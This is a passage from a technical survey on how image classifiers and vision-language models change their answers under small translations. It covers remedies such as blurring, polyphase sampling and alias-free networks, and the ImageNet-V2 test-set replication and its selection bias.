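If the error rate is still e after the movement, the flip rate is at most 2e, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can flip on at most 2% of images. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult images wherever they are in the frame, which keeps their flip rates well below this limit.

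The bound helps explain why more accurate classifiers tend to flip less often, since a lower error rate lowers the maximum flip rate. The flip rate can also be used to find a minimum error rate without any labels. If a classifier flips on 30% of a set of photographs, and its error rate is the same before and after the movement, it must be wrong on at least 15% of them. But the bound applies only to the images used to measure the errors, so 99% accuracy on a test set does not limit the flip rate on the different pictures that a machine encounters later.

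### Worst-case searches

The flip rate describes the effect of a fixed or random movement. To find out whether any small movement would change the predicted class, researchers try every change in an allowed set. Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every change, whether or not that class is correct. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every change.

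In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured worst-case accuracy for movements much larger than one pixel. They rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees and translated them by up to 24 pixels along each axis, filling the empty areas with black. They tried 31 angles and five offsets per axis on each photograph, for a total of 775 combinations. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63.4% after one random rotation and translation, and to 31.4% under the worst of the 775 combinations for each photograph.

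Translation alone reduced accuracy less. Accuracy was 73.2% after a random translation and 60.4% when each photograph was tested in the worst of its 25 positions. The gap of almost 13 points comes from photographs that the network classifies correctly in some positions and wrongly in others. Neighbouring positions on this grid are 12 pixels apart, so a finer search could only widen the gap.

A translation of 24 pixels pushes part of the picture out of the frame, and this lost content could explain the lower accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing the photographs on a larger black canvas, where nothing leaves the frame, and training new networks on these images. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy under translation fell further, to 28.0%, but on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, it rose from 66.2% to 83.4%. Lost content seems to account for much of the drop in accuracy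 on very small pictures, though not on ImageNet.

The failures are also scattered. As a photograph turns, the network's answer may go from right to wrong and back several times. The usual technique for finding adversarial examples works poorly here because it follows the slope of the network's error uphill from a starting point and gets stuck on the nearest small peak. After 200 such steps, accuracy was still 63.1%. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst lowered it to 47.8%. A tester can therefore find this kind of failure with a few random trials and no access to the network's weights.

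### Realistic one-pixel translations

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested one-pixel shifts using realistic translations rather than circular ones. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and moved a 224-pixel window across each. The main object in each photograph stays visible wherever the window goes.

The models tested include ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images. The table shows how often a one-pixel translation changed the result. In the "worst case" columns, an image counts as changed if at least one of the allowed translations changes its result.

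| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Class changes, random | Class changes, worst case | Retrieved image changes, random | Retrieved image changes, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

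The abstract of *Lost in Translation* gives a figure of approximately 40% of test images for state-of-the-art models, far above any of the rates for class changes. That figure comes from the last column, which covers the features a network computes. Shifman and Weiss tested these as well as the final label because other programs often use them. They used each photograph's features to retrieve the most similar picture from 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether the translated photograph retrieved the same one. At least one translation changed the retrieved picture for 37.6% of photographs with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP.

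This test is very strict because a tiny change in the features can swap two candidates that are almost equally similar to the photograph. Every candidate belongs to the correct class, so a swap is never a classification error. In one example, different crops of a photograph of a lens cap retrieved four different pictures, all reasonable matches. The measure also does not follow accuracy from one dataset to another. On Places365, a collection of scenes, DINOv2 classified only 49.0% of pictures correctly, but its retrieved picture changed for 25.1% in the worst case, compared with 37.6% on ImageNet.

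For a system that acts on the label, the relevant figures for DINOv2 are 2.4% and 6.6%. If the allowed translations are the eight neighbouring positions of the window, all equally likely, an image whose label flips at all does so at about three of them on average (8 × 2.4 / 6.6 ≈ 2.9). The flips are therefore concentrated in a small minority of quite unstable photographs, while most photographs keep their label under one-pixel translations.

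With translations of up to nine pixels, the random flip rate was 4.1% for DINOv2 and 8.4% for ResNet-50. More than half of this sensitivity was already present at one pixel, which fits the aliasing account better than the idea that networks fail because useful content moves out of view. The worst-case rates grew faster than the random rates, to 15.8% and 30.2%, partly because a larger set of translations offers more chances to fail.

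Larger-scale training did not remove the problem. ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet in the ordinary way, was about as steady as DINOv2, and OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50. With 1,000 photographs, the 0.9-point worst-case difference between ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 is too small to rank them. Shifman and Weiss also plotted DINOv2's probability for the correct class as the window moved and found regular oscillations, which they attribute to the patch grid.

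Michaeli and Soudry trained two sizes of XCiT, a transformer that first passes the picture through several convolutions. A random circular translation changed the smaller model's answer on 16.3% of images and the larger model's on 8.6%. They also measured worst-case accuracy over all whole-pixel circular translations of up to six pixels along each axis. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 70.4% on unmoved images to 50.9%, and the larger model's fell from 82.0% to 70.9%.

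When the worst-case test was repeated with realistic translations and more models, an ordinary vision transformer lost more accuracy than XCiT, Swin or CvT, a transformer with built-in convolutions. But it did better than these three when the image moved by fractions of a pixel. A model's stability under one kind of movement is therefore weak evidence that it will be stable under another.

### Newer encoders and vision-language models

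The sensitivity persists in newer models, although few recent experiments use one-pixel translations and ImageNet labels. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) studied DINOv2 and DINOv3 on tasks such as segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Ercan ran each picture through the model four times with the patch grid in different positions, then aligned and averaged the outputs. If the grid's position made no difference, averaging would change nothing. On ADE20K, a standard segmentation test, averaging raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 48.8% to 49.6% for DINOv3 and from 43.8% to 45.2% for DINOv2. The effect was small but appeared in every setting Ercan tried. These gains do not show how often a one-pixel shift would change the label of a whole image.

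*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) provides more direct evidence on vision-language models by comparing their answers to questions about pictures before and after small changes. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after a circular translation of two pixels. The probability it gave to "yes" changed a lot, so the answer did not flip merely because the two options had been almost equally probable.

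Rosenfeld and colleagues used eight circular translations of 4 to 16 pixels, and Wani and colleagues later used the same eight. The table combines results from both papers. Its first three rows use NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs that models find hard, and the other rows use SEED-Bench, a broader set of multiple-choice questions. "Images affected" refers to images for which at least one of the eight translations changed the answer.

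| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 9.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% |

These rates are higher than those for one-pixel translations of ImageNet photographs, but the two are only roughly comparable because the movements here are larger and a circular translation leaves a visible seam where opposite edges meet. A circular translation can also change the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left. Such changes do not explain most of the flips, because questions that do not depend on position were affected too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SEED-Bench, translation affected 31% of the images in counting questions, 26% in questions about location and 14% in questions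 about the scene as a whole.

Reducing images to 90% of their size changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini's, but only 2% of those from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. LLaVA-1.5 limits its input to 336 × 336 pixels, and this resizing probably undoes most of the change before the network receives the image. The effect of a small physical or digital change can therefore depend on a resizing step that a hazard analyst may not know about.

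As with the ImageNet classifiers, unstable answers were wrong more often than stable ones. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer under all of the visual changes for 71% of questions, and 88% of those answers were right. Its overall accuracy was 78.7%, so it was right on only about 56% of the remaining questions. That is not much better than guessing, since many of the questions have two possible answers. An engineer could use instability as a warning sign, but 12% of the stable answers were also wrong.

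Wani and colleagues found no sign that larger vision-language models are steadier. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B but changed its answer more often under every change they tried. Among image classifiers, by contrast, accuracy and steadiness tend to improve together. The Gemma result is consistent with the bound because both models still make so many errors that their accuracy hardly limits their flip rates. The scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the listed answers, may also work poorly for some models. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored only 44.1% under it, far below the smallest, and Wani and colleagues do not rely on that result.

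For more recent frontier models, the closest evidence concerns brightness. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports how often slight changes of exposure altered models' answers to reasoning questions about pictures. GPT-5.5 changed 9.6% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 changed 21.7%, although their accuracies on the unaltered pictures were similar, at 93.2% and 91.8%. If each flip compares the original picture with one altered copy, the bound implies that Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the altered pictures was at least 21.7 − 8.2 = 13.5%, so the exposure change reduced its accuracy by at least five points. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives a minimum error rate of 2.8%, which is compatible with no loss of accuracy. An analyst would list a change of exposure as a physical deviation, unlike a one-pixel translation, but might well have judged changes this slight to be harmless.

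## Trials of architectures and training methods meant to remove the sensitivity

Trials of remedies give better evidence about why networks' answers flip than comparisons of existing networks do. Comparisons can't settle the cause because two networks usually differ in layers, training data and accuracy at once. In a trial, the experimenter changes part of a network or its training, then measures the flip rate again, along with any loss of accuracy or speed.

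### Training on moved pictures

The simplest remedy is to keep the same network and vary the size and position of objects in the training images. Azulay and Weiss tried this with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy without augmentation, one on images randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, and one on images randomly enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation made predictions less likely to change after a one-pixel shift, but mainly for the range of sizes and positions it had covered. They saw no evidence that the networks had learned to ignore position in general.

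Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) found the same limit with a different test in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 on randomly translated CIFAR-10 images. Circular translations of up to three pixels then changed its prediction on only 2.2% of test images, but this rose to 15.1% when the test images were turned upside down.

Augmentation helps a lot on images that resemble the training images. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 trials, it cut the flip rate of a VGG network from 11.9% to 3.4%. An engineer who knows how a camera will frame its subjects can use this. But augmentation gives little assurance for unfamiliar images, and *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) also states that it does not enforce true invariance.

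### Networks without subsampling

If subsampling causes the flips, a network with a stride of 1 throughout should have none. Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and both reached about 80% accuracy. They then placed the test images on a black background at sizes absent from the training data. Only the network without subsampling was perfectly translation invariant.

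This is the clearest causal result in the literature, but it comes from very small images. Without subsampling, ResNet-50's final feature maps would have 1,024 times as many positions to compute and store.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy, BlurPool, blurs feature maps before subsampling them, in both strided convolutions and max-pooling layers. A strided convolution is replaced by a convolution with a stride of 1, followed by a ReLU and then a blur that keeps every second value. The blur's weights are fixed, so it adds no learned parameters.

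On ImageNet, Zhang found that blurs two, three and five values wide raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. Doubling the number of layers, by moving to ResNet-101, raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because blurring discards detail. Zhang attributes this gain to regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting chance details in its training photographs.

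Azulay and Weiss then ran Zhang's networks, with the widest blur, through their own protocols. When small photographs were embedded in a black background, a one-pixel translation still changed the answer about 15% of the time. Under the crop protocol, the rate was near zero for typical photographs but reached 20% for the least typical ones, compared with about 30% without the blur. They attribute the remaining sensitivity to the nonlinear steps that follow the blur. Part of it may come from aliasing that was never removed, because Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet and DenseNet without a blur to save computation.

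### Choosing the sampling grid from the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić used a different method, adaptive polyphase sampling. A layer with a stride of 2 can keep either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered values of a row, which are called the row's polyphase components. An ordinary layer always keeps the same component. Their layer computes the square root of the sum of squares for each component and keeps the one with the larger result.

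In the row 0 5 0 0 0 2, the values in odd positions are 0 0 0 and those in even positions are 5 0 2, so the layer keeps the stronger set, 5 0 2. A circular translation by one pixel gives 2 0 5 0 0 0. The stronger set is now in the odd positions, and the layer keeps 2 5 0, which is the same three numbers moved one place along. Every later convolution and ReLU therefore produces the same values in different positions, and global average pooling removes the difference. For an image and a stride of s, the layer chooses among s² grids.

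The polyphase method leaves aliasing in place but ensures that a picture and its translated copy are aliased in exactly the same way. It brought the flip rate to zero on CIFAR-10 even before training, so the property comes from the architecture, not the learned weights. On ImageNet, Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 without any translated pictures and tested it with circular translations of up to 32 pixels. The ordinary network's prediction flipped on 19.6% of images, compared with 12.1% for the version with the widest blur and none for the polyphase version. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with the ordinary network to 67.1% with the polyphase version.

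On the upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures, the polyphase network's predictions still never changed when the pictures were shifted, but its accuracy was 44.8%. An engineer who monitored only consistency would have seen a perfect score and missed the low accuracy.

Later versions refine the choice of grid. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version in which a small trained network scores the candidate grids, and extends it to networks that compute with complex numbers. The scoring network has a stride of 1 and global pooling, so its scores don't depend on position either.

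### Removing aliasing from the nonlinear steps

Polyphase sampling works only for whole-pixel translations. A half-pixel translation creates values that were on none of the original grids. To handle fractional translations too, Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt-T so that no step causes harmful aliasing. Before each subsampling step, the network removes every frequency too high for the coarser grid to represent. It replaces the usual nonlinear step with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², which has trainable coefficients and is computed on a temporary grid one and a half times as fine. Its normalisation layers divide a whole layer by one number instead of dividing each position by a separate number, as the original did.

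They made these changes one at a time, which gives a rough breakdown of the causes. The original network changed its prediction on 8.0% of images after a random half-pixel translation, and on 7.3% once it had quadratic activations. Filtering before subsampling reduced this to 3.4%, but accuracy fell to 79.0%, because ConvNeXt subsamples before its first nonlinear step and so the filter only made the input coarser. Adding a nonlinear step before that filter recovered most of the lost accuracy. Predictions still changed on about 3% of images until the finer grid removed the aliasing from the activations, after which none changed. Azulay and Weiss's diagnosis of the blurred networks therefore looks right, at least for this architecture.

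The table compares both approaches on ConvNeXt-T and on XCiT-Small, which Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt in a similar way. All the translations are circular.

| Network | Accuracy | Flips, whole pixels | Flips, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, standard | 82.1% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt-T, polyphase | 82.1% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt-T, alias-free | 81.0% | 0% | 0% | 418 hours |
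| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 69 hours |
| XCiT-Small, polyphase | 81.3% | 0% | 6.0% | 98 hours |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 487 hours |

The alias-free networks lose little accuracy, but they are slower. The standard ConvNeXt-T takes 1.4 milliseconds per image and the alias-free version takes 9.2, a difference that could matter in a vehicle. Michaeli and colleagues expect that custom GPU code would narrow the gap.

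Michaeli and colleagues also tested the ConvNeXt models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects. Fractional translations never changed the alias-free network's accuracy. For the other two networks, the share of accuracy lost to translations grew with the severity of the defects, from about 5% to as much as 23%. A guideword analysis would list fog and noise as physical deviations, but it would not list the fractional translations that they made these two networks more sensitive to.

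### Vision transformers

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied the polyphase idea to transformers. Their patch step tests every possible position of the patch grid and keeps the one whose patch vectors have the most energy. The attention windows and patch merging follow the same principle, and the position codes use circular distance, so opposite edges count as neighbours. For Swin-T on ImageNet, the flip rate under circular translations fell from 13.3% to 0.02%. Accuracy rose slightly, but the four modified transformers processed 10% to 20% fewer pictures per second. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* reports a similar method that reached 100% consistency. The method raised accuracy by 20 points on average when the test used the worst of 30 translations for each picture.

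An alias-free transformer needs a different kind of attention because ordinary attention compares patches with one another and passes the results through a softmax, a nonlinear step that doesn't work well with fractional translations. XCiT instead compares each pair of channels by multiplying their values at every position and adding up the products. When the picture moves, both channels move together, so the sums and the mixing weights computed from them stay the same.

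Michaeli and Soudry kept XCiT's usual activation function but applied it on a finer grid, because polynomial activations cut the smaller model's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. As a result, their network still changes its prediction on about 0.5% of images.

### Why the guarantees do not cover a turning camera

All these guarantees concern circular translations, and no useful classifier can have the same guarantee for realistic ones. Suppose a long strip has a photograph of a dog at one end and a photograph of a ship at the other, each 224 pixels wide, and a 224-pixel window slides along the strip one pixel at a time. Every step is a realistic translation. If no step could change the output, the network would have to give the same output for the dog and the ship. The argument works for any two pictures, so only a network that ignores its input is exactly invariant to realistic translations.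 The argument doesn't apply to circular translations because they can only rearrange the pixels of one picture.

The argument shows only that the label must change at least once along the way, so it doesn't justify a flip rate of several per cent. But it means that performance under realistic translations has to be measured.

Small differences at the edge can also affect the whole picture because, as Chaman and Dokmanić explain, each layer amplifies them and carries them further inwards. In a polyphase layer, a new column of pixels might also change which grid is the strongest, and then every value the layer passes on would change.

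The measured gains are smaller as a result. On ImageNet, the polyphase design of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues reduced Swin-T's flip rate under realistic translations from 7.6% to 6.8%. The gains for their four transformers ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, but each model was trained only once, so the smallest may be noise.

Alias-free networks are more accurate under small translations. Michaeli and colleagues measured worst-case accuracy under realistic translations of up to 10 pixels. Their alias-free ConvNeXt scored 2.9 percentage points higher than the standard version and 2.0 points higher than the polyphase version, although its accuracy on unshifted images was lower.

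Shifman and Weiss tested the same alias-free network on their 1,000 photographs. In the worst case, a realistic one-pixel translation changed the network's label for 2.7% of the photographs, compared with 10.2% for the standard ConvNeXt-T. It changed which picture the network retrieved as most similar for 10.2% of them, compared with 40.8% for the standard network. A circular one-pixel translation would have changed neither the label nor the retrieved picture, although a person could hardly tell the two kinds of translation apart.

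### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy designed for realistic translations, which works with any trained classifier and needs no retraining. It has four steps:

1. Take every square crop of k × k pixels from an image of n × n pixels.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
3. Keep crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, and choose the highest-scoring one.
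4. Run the classifier on that crop alone.

When the camera turns slightly, most of the crops stay in view and keep their scores, though their positions shift slightly. If the highest-scoring crop is among them, the classifier receives the same pixels and must give the same answer. The score does not have to indicate where the object is. One version of the score multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and applies a modulo operation. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs that stand out from their surroundings.

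The theorem assumes that the highest score is equally likely to occur at any crop position. Then the probability that some realistic translation of up to Δ pixels changes the output is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The proof counts the possible crop positions, of which an image has n − k + 1 along each axis. The image and all its allowed translations together contain n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions along each axis, and n − k + 1 − 2Δ of these appear in every version. If the highest-scoring crop in the whole collection is one that all versions share, the method selects it in every version. The probability of this is the ratio of shared positions to total positions, squared because there are two axes.

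With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the ratio is 83/87, and its square is 0.910. At least 91% of images should therefore keep the same output under every one-pixel translation. Smaller crops raise this bound but remove more of the image. A 140-pixel crop discards 61% of a 224-pixel image. Taking 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel images should not reduce accuracy compared with the usual procedure, but the bound would then be only (31/35)², or 78%.

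The table shows results for 140-pixel crops and the random score. The last three columns give worst-case changes under realistic translations.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Retrieved image, 1 pixel | Label, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 5.7% | 34.4% | 14.4% |
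| ConvNeXt-L with crop selection | 78.1% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 13.8% |

Labels change much less often than the bound allows, because a good classifier often gives two different crops the same label. DINOv2's accuracy was 82.4% with the Mexican hat score, so it lost about 1.5 points with either score. ConvNeXt-L lost more than five points with the random score and gained almost nothing for translations of up to nine pixels. The method suits models that classify partial views well.

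The guarantee is a bound on a proportion of images, so it doesn't certify any particular image, and it depends on the assumption about where the highest score falls. Images of a clear sky or a blank wall, where many crops have the same score, could break that assumption. The method also handles only whole-pixel translations. Shifman and Weiss suggest enlarging the picture first to cover fractional ones but have not tested this. The method is exact for circular translations because the set of crops never changes, and DINOv2 then keeps an accuracy of 83.9%.

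### Aliasing as a partial cause

Aliasing clearly contributes to the sensitivity. Prediction flips disappeared when Azulay and Weiss removed subsampling, and the last half-pixel flips in ConvNeXt disappeared when Michaeli and colleagues addressed aliasing in the nonlinear steps. Alias-free networks also keep more of their advantage when new content enters the frame than polyphase sampling, which leaves the aliasing in place and helps only modestly in that case.

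It is harder to say how much of the sensitivity to realistic translations comes from aliasing. The alias-free ConvNeXt-T had about three quarters fewer worst-case label changes than the standard version for one-pixel translations, and half as many for translations of up to nine pixels (12.3% against 24.8%). The two networks also differ in padding, normalisation and activation function, so these reductions do not isolate the effect of aliasing. The smaller reduction at nine pixels would be expected if changes of content matter more as the translation grows.

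Reducing label changes with one of these methods doesn't prove that aliasing caused them. Crop selection removes about four fifths of DINOv2's label changes under one-pixel shifts without altering any of its aliased layers. Augmentation changes only the weights, and it also reduces label changes for images like those in training. The alias-free network still changes its label for 2.7% of photographs. Those changes must come from the pixels that enter and leave at the edges, because the network is exactly invariant to every other effect of the shift. Some of those photographs may have been so close to a tie between two classes that any change to the image would have changed the label, but Shifman and Weiss did not report how many.

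## ImageNet-V2: repeating the collection of a test set

Translation experiments alter existing photographs, but a deployed classifier must also classify photographs that did not exist when it was tested. The direct way to measure how well it does so is to collect new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this by dataset replication. They repeated, as closely as they could, the procedures that had produced two well-known test sets, and then ran existing classifiers on the new images. They tried to change nothing, whereas ObjectNet's creators deliberately varied pose, background and viewpoint.

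They also worried that published accuracies might be too high. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost ten years, and anyone who tries many designs and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck on those images.

### Rebuilding the two test sets

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frog and truck. Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word, because the mix of words within a class matters. For example, the most common word in the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber". They then drew new pictures from the 25 most common words for each class, in the original proportions. One author picked pictures using the same instruction sheet as the students who had picked the originals,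 and another checked the choices, as the original researchers had done. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures.

Recht and colleagues modeled their new ImageNet test set on the original validation set, whose photographs came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr with the same kind of queries for photographs from the year after the original collection ended in July 2012, and added a second year for classes with too few photographs. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have relied on a model trained on ImageNet. They collected 208,145 candidate photographs.

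Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 photographs with the name and definition of one class, and ticked the ones that showed it. The instructions closely followed those used for the original ImageNet. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Each grid contained at least six photographs from the original validation set, so the same workers judged old and new photographs.

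Recht and colleagues used the selection frequencies to match the new set to the old one. For each class, they calculated the share of old photographs in each of five frequency bands (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new photographs in the same proportions. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old.

Finally, they looked at all 10,000 photographs themselves and replaced any that were mislabeled or obviously different from the original set. At one stage, about half of the new photographs labeled "great white shark" showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some with photographs of live sharks. They ran no classifier on the photographs until the review was over. It took 33 rounds and produced the final set, ImageNet-V2.

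### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every classifier lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples. AlexNet is the convolutional network that won the 2012 competition. Random filters and Fisher vectors are older methods that do not train a deep network.

| Classifier | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
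|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random filters | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | ImageNet | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

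These are large losses. PyramidNet's error rate on CIFAR-10 almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. On ImageNet, the best model's accuracy with five guesses fell from 96% to 90%, which is about what the winner of the 2013 competition scored on the original images.

The order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet, first on the old ImageNet photographs, came third on the new ones, and ResNet-152 kept its 21st place. A straight line predicts the new ImageNet accuracy well:

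acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent. A network that scored 75% on the old photographs should score about 63% on the new ones, a drop of 12 points. The slope is greater than 1, so the drop shrinks by about a tenth of a point for each extra point of original accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69 and the drop shrinks much faster. The ImageNet line does not extend to Fisher vectors, for which it predicts 19% instead of 24%. Recht and colleagues found a curve that fits all the models, and they offer a simple statistical model that would produce it.

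### Chance, overuse and a difference between the pictures

Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the populations of pictures from which they come. If L is a classifier's error rate, the increase in errors has three parts:

L_S′ − L_S = (L_D − L_S) + (L_D′ − L_D) + (L_S′ − L_D′).

Recht and colleagues call L_D − L_S the adaptivity gap. It measures how much repeated use of the old test set has lowered the error rate measured on it. The distribution gap, L_D′ − L_D, is the effect of differences between the two populations. The generalization gap, L_S′ − L_D′, is sampling error, because nobody had tuned a classifier on the new pictures.

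Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 photographs, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy, and the 99.99% interval extends about two.

Later, more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than earlier ones. If overuse of the test set had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because they are the product of more rounds of tuning and their scores should be more inflated. Recht and colleagues also swapped the validation photographs for 50,000 of the training photographs and retrained ResNet-50, and did this with five different batches. Although these photographs had never served as the test set, accuracy with five guesses was about 92.6% on every batch, compared with 92.5% on the usual validation set and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2.

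Recht and colleagues concede that these checks do not rule out overuse that caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model. Such a drop could have lowered the line without reducing its slope. Testing for it would require photographs from the original collection that somebody had kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

That leaves the distribution gap as the leading explanation, but they could not say what the difference was. On CIFAR-10 they tried several ideas:

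- About 800 of the 10,000 old test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, which makes the old set easier, but by less than one point.
- Retuning the training settings of a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new pictures only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new pictures to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best.
- A network trained to tell old pictures from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, little better than a coin toss.

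Nine graduate students also labelled the pictures that classifiers found hardest, about 5% of each set. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new pictures. An analyst who compared the two sets, looking for a physical deviation, would probably have found none.

### Three test sets from one pool

Recht and colleagues then showed how strongly the result depends on which photographs they chose. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool. One used only photographs with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected photographs in each class. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

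| Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The range from −11.8 to +2.1 is about as wide as the difference in accuracy between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy. So a detail of how researchers pick test photographs can change measured accuracy as much as several years of progress in network design.

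Selection frequency predicts how hard a photograph is for a classifier, but it doesn't identify what makes it hard. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and colour filters as possible reasons. An analyst could derive some of these from guidewords, but selection frequency itself describes how people respond to a picture, so it is not a physical deviation.

Workers selected the new photographs in the middle row of the table more often than the old ones (0.85 against 0.71), yet classifiers did worse on them. Either something besides selection frequency makes the new photographs harder, or the measured frequencies are misleading.

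### How noisy votes bias the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the selection frequencies are misleading, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph. The errors average out over all photographs, but not over those chosen because of their votes.

The paper explains this with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. If we toss each coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads every time, their results so far will match those of the trick coins. But they are still fair, so ten more tosses of each will give about five heads.

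The Flickr pool resembles the pile of fair coins. Most of its photographs had never passed any human check, so many were poor examples of their class. A photograph from this pool with eight votes out of ten is more likely to have got them by luck than an ImageNet photograph with the same score, because ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the poor examples. Matching on votes therefore gives the new set lower true selection frequencies than the old one.

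Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a toy model in which s is a photograph's true selection frequency. In the raw pool, s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean α/(α + β). In the target, the old test set, s follows Beta(α + 1, β), which gives more weight to higher values. For each photograph, n annotators vote, and the replicators accept it with a probability proportional to how common its vote count is in the target divided by how common that count is in the pool.

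If the votes revealed s exactly, the chance of acceptance would be proportional to s, and the replica would match the target. With k votes out of n, it is proportional to k + α instead. A photograph with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its overall chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. The extra α lets in photographs that should have stayed out. The accepted photographs then follow a mixture of the two distributions:

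replica = n/(n + α + β) · target + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · raw pool.

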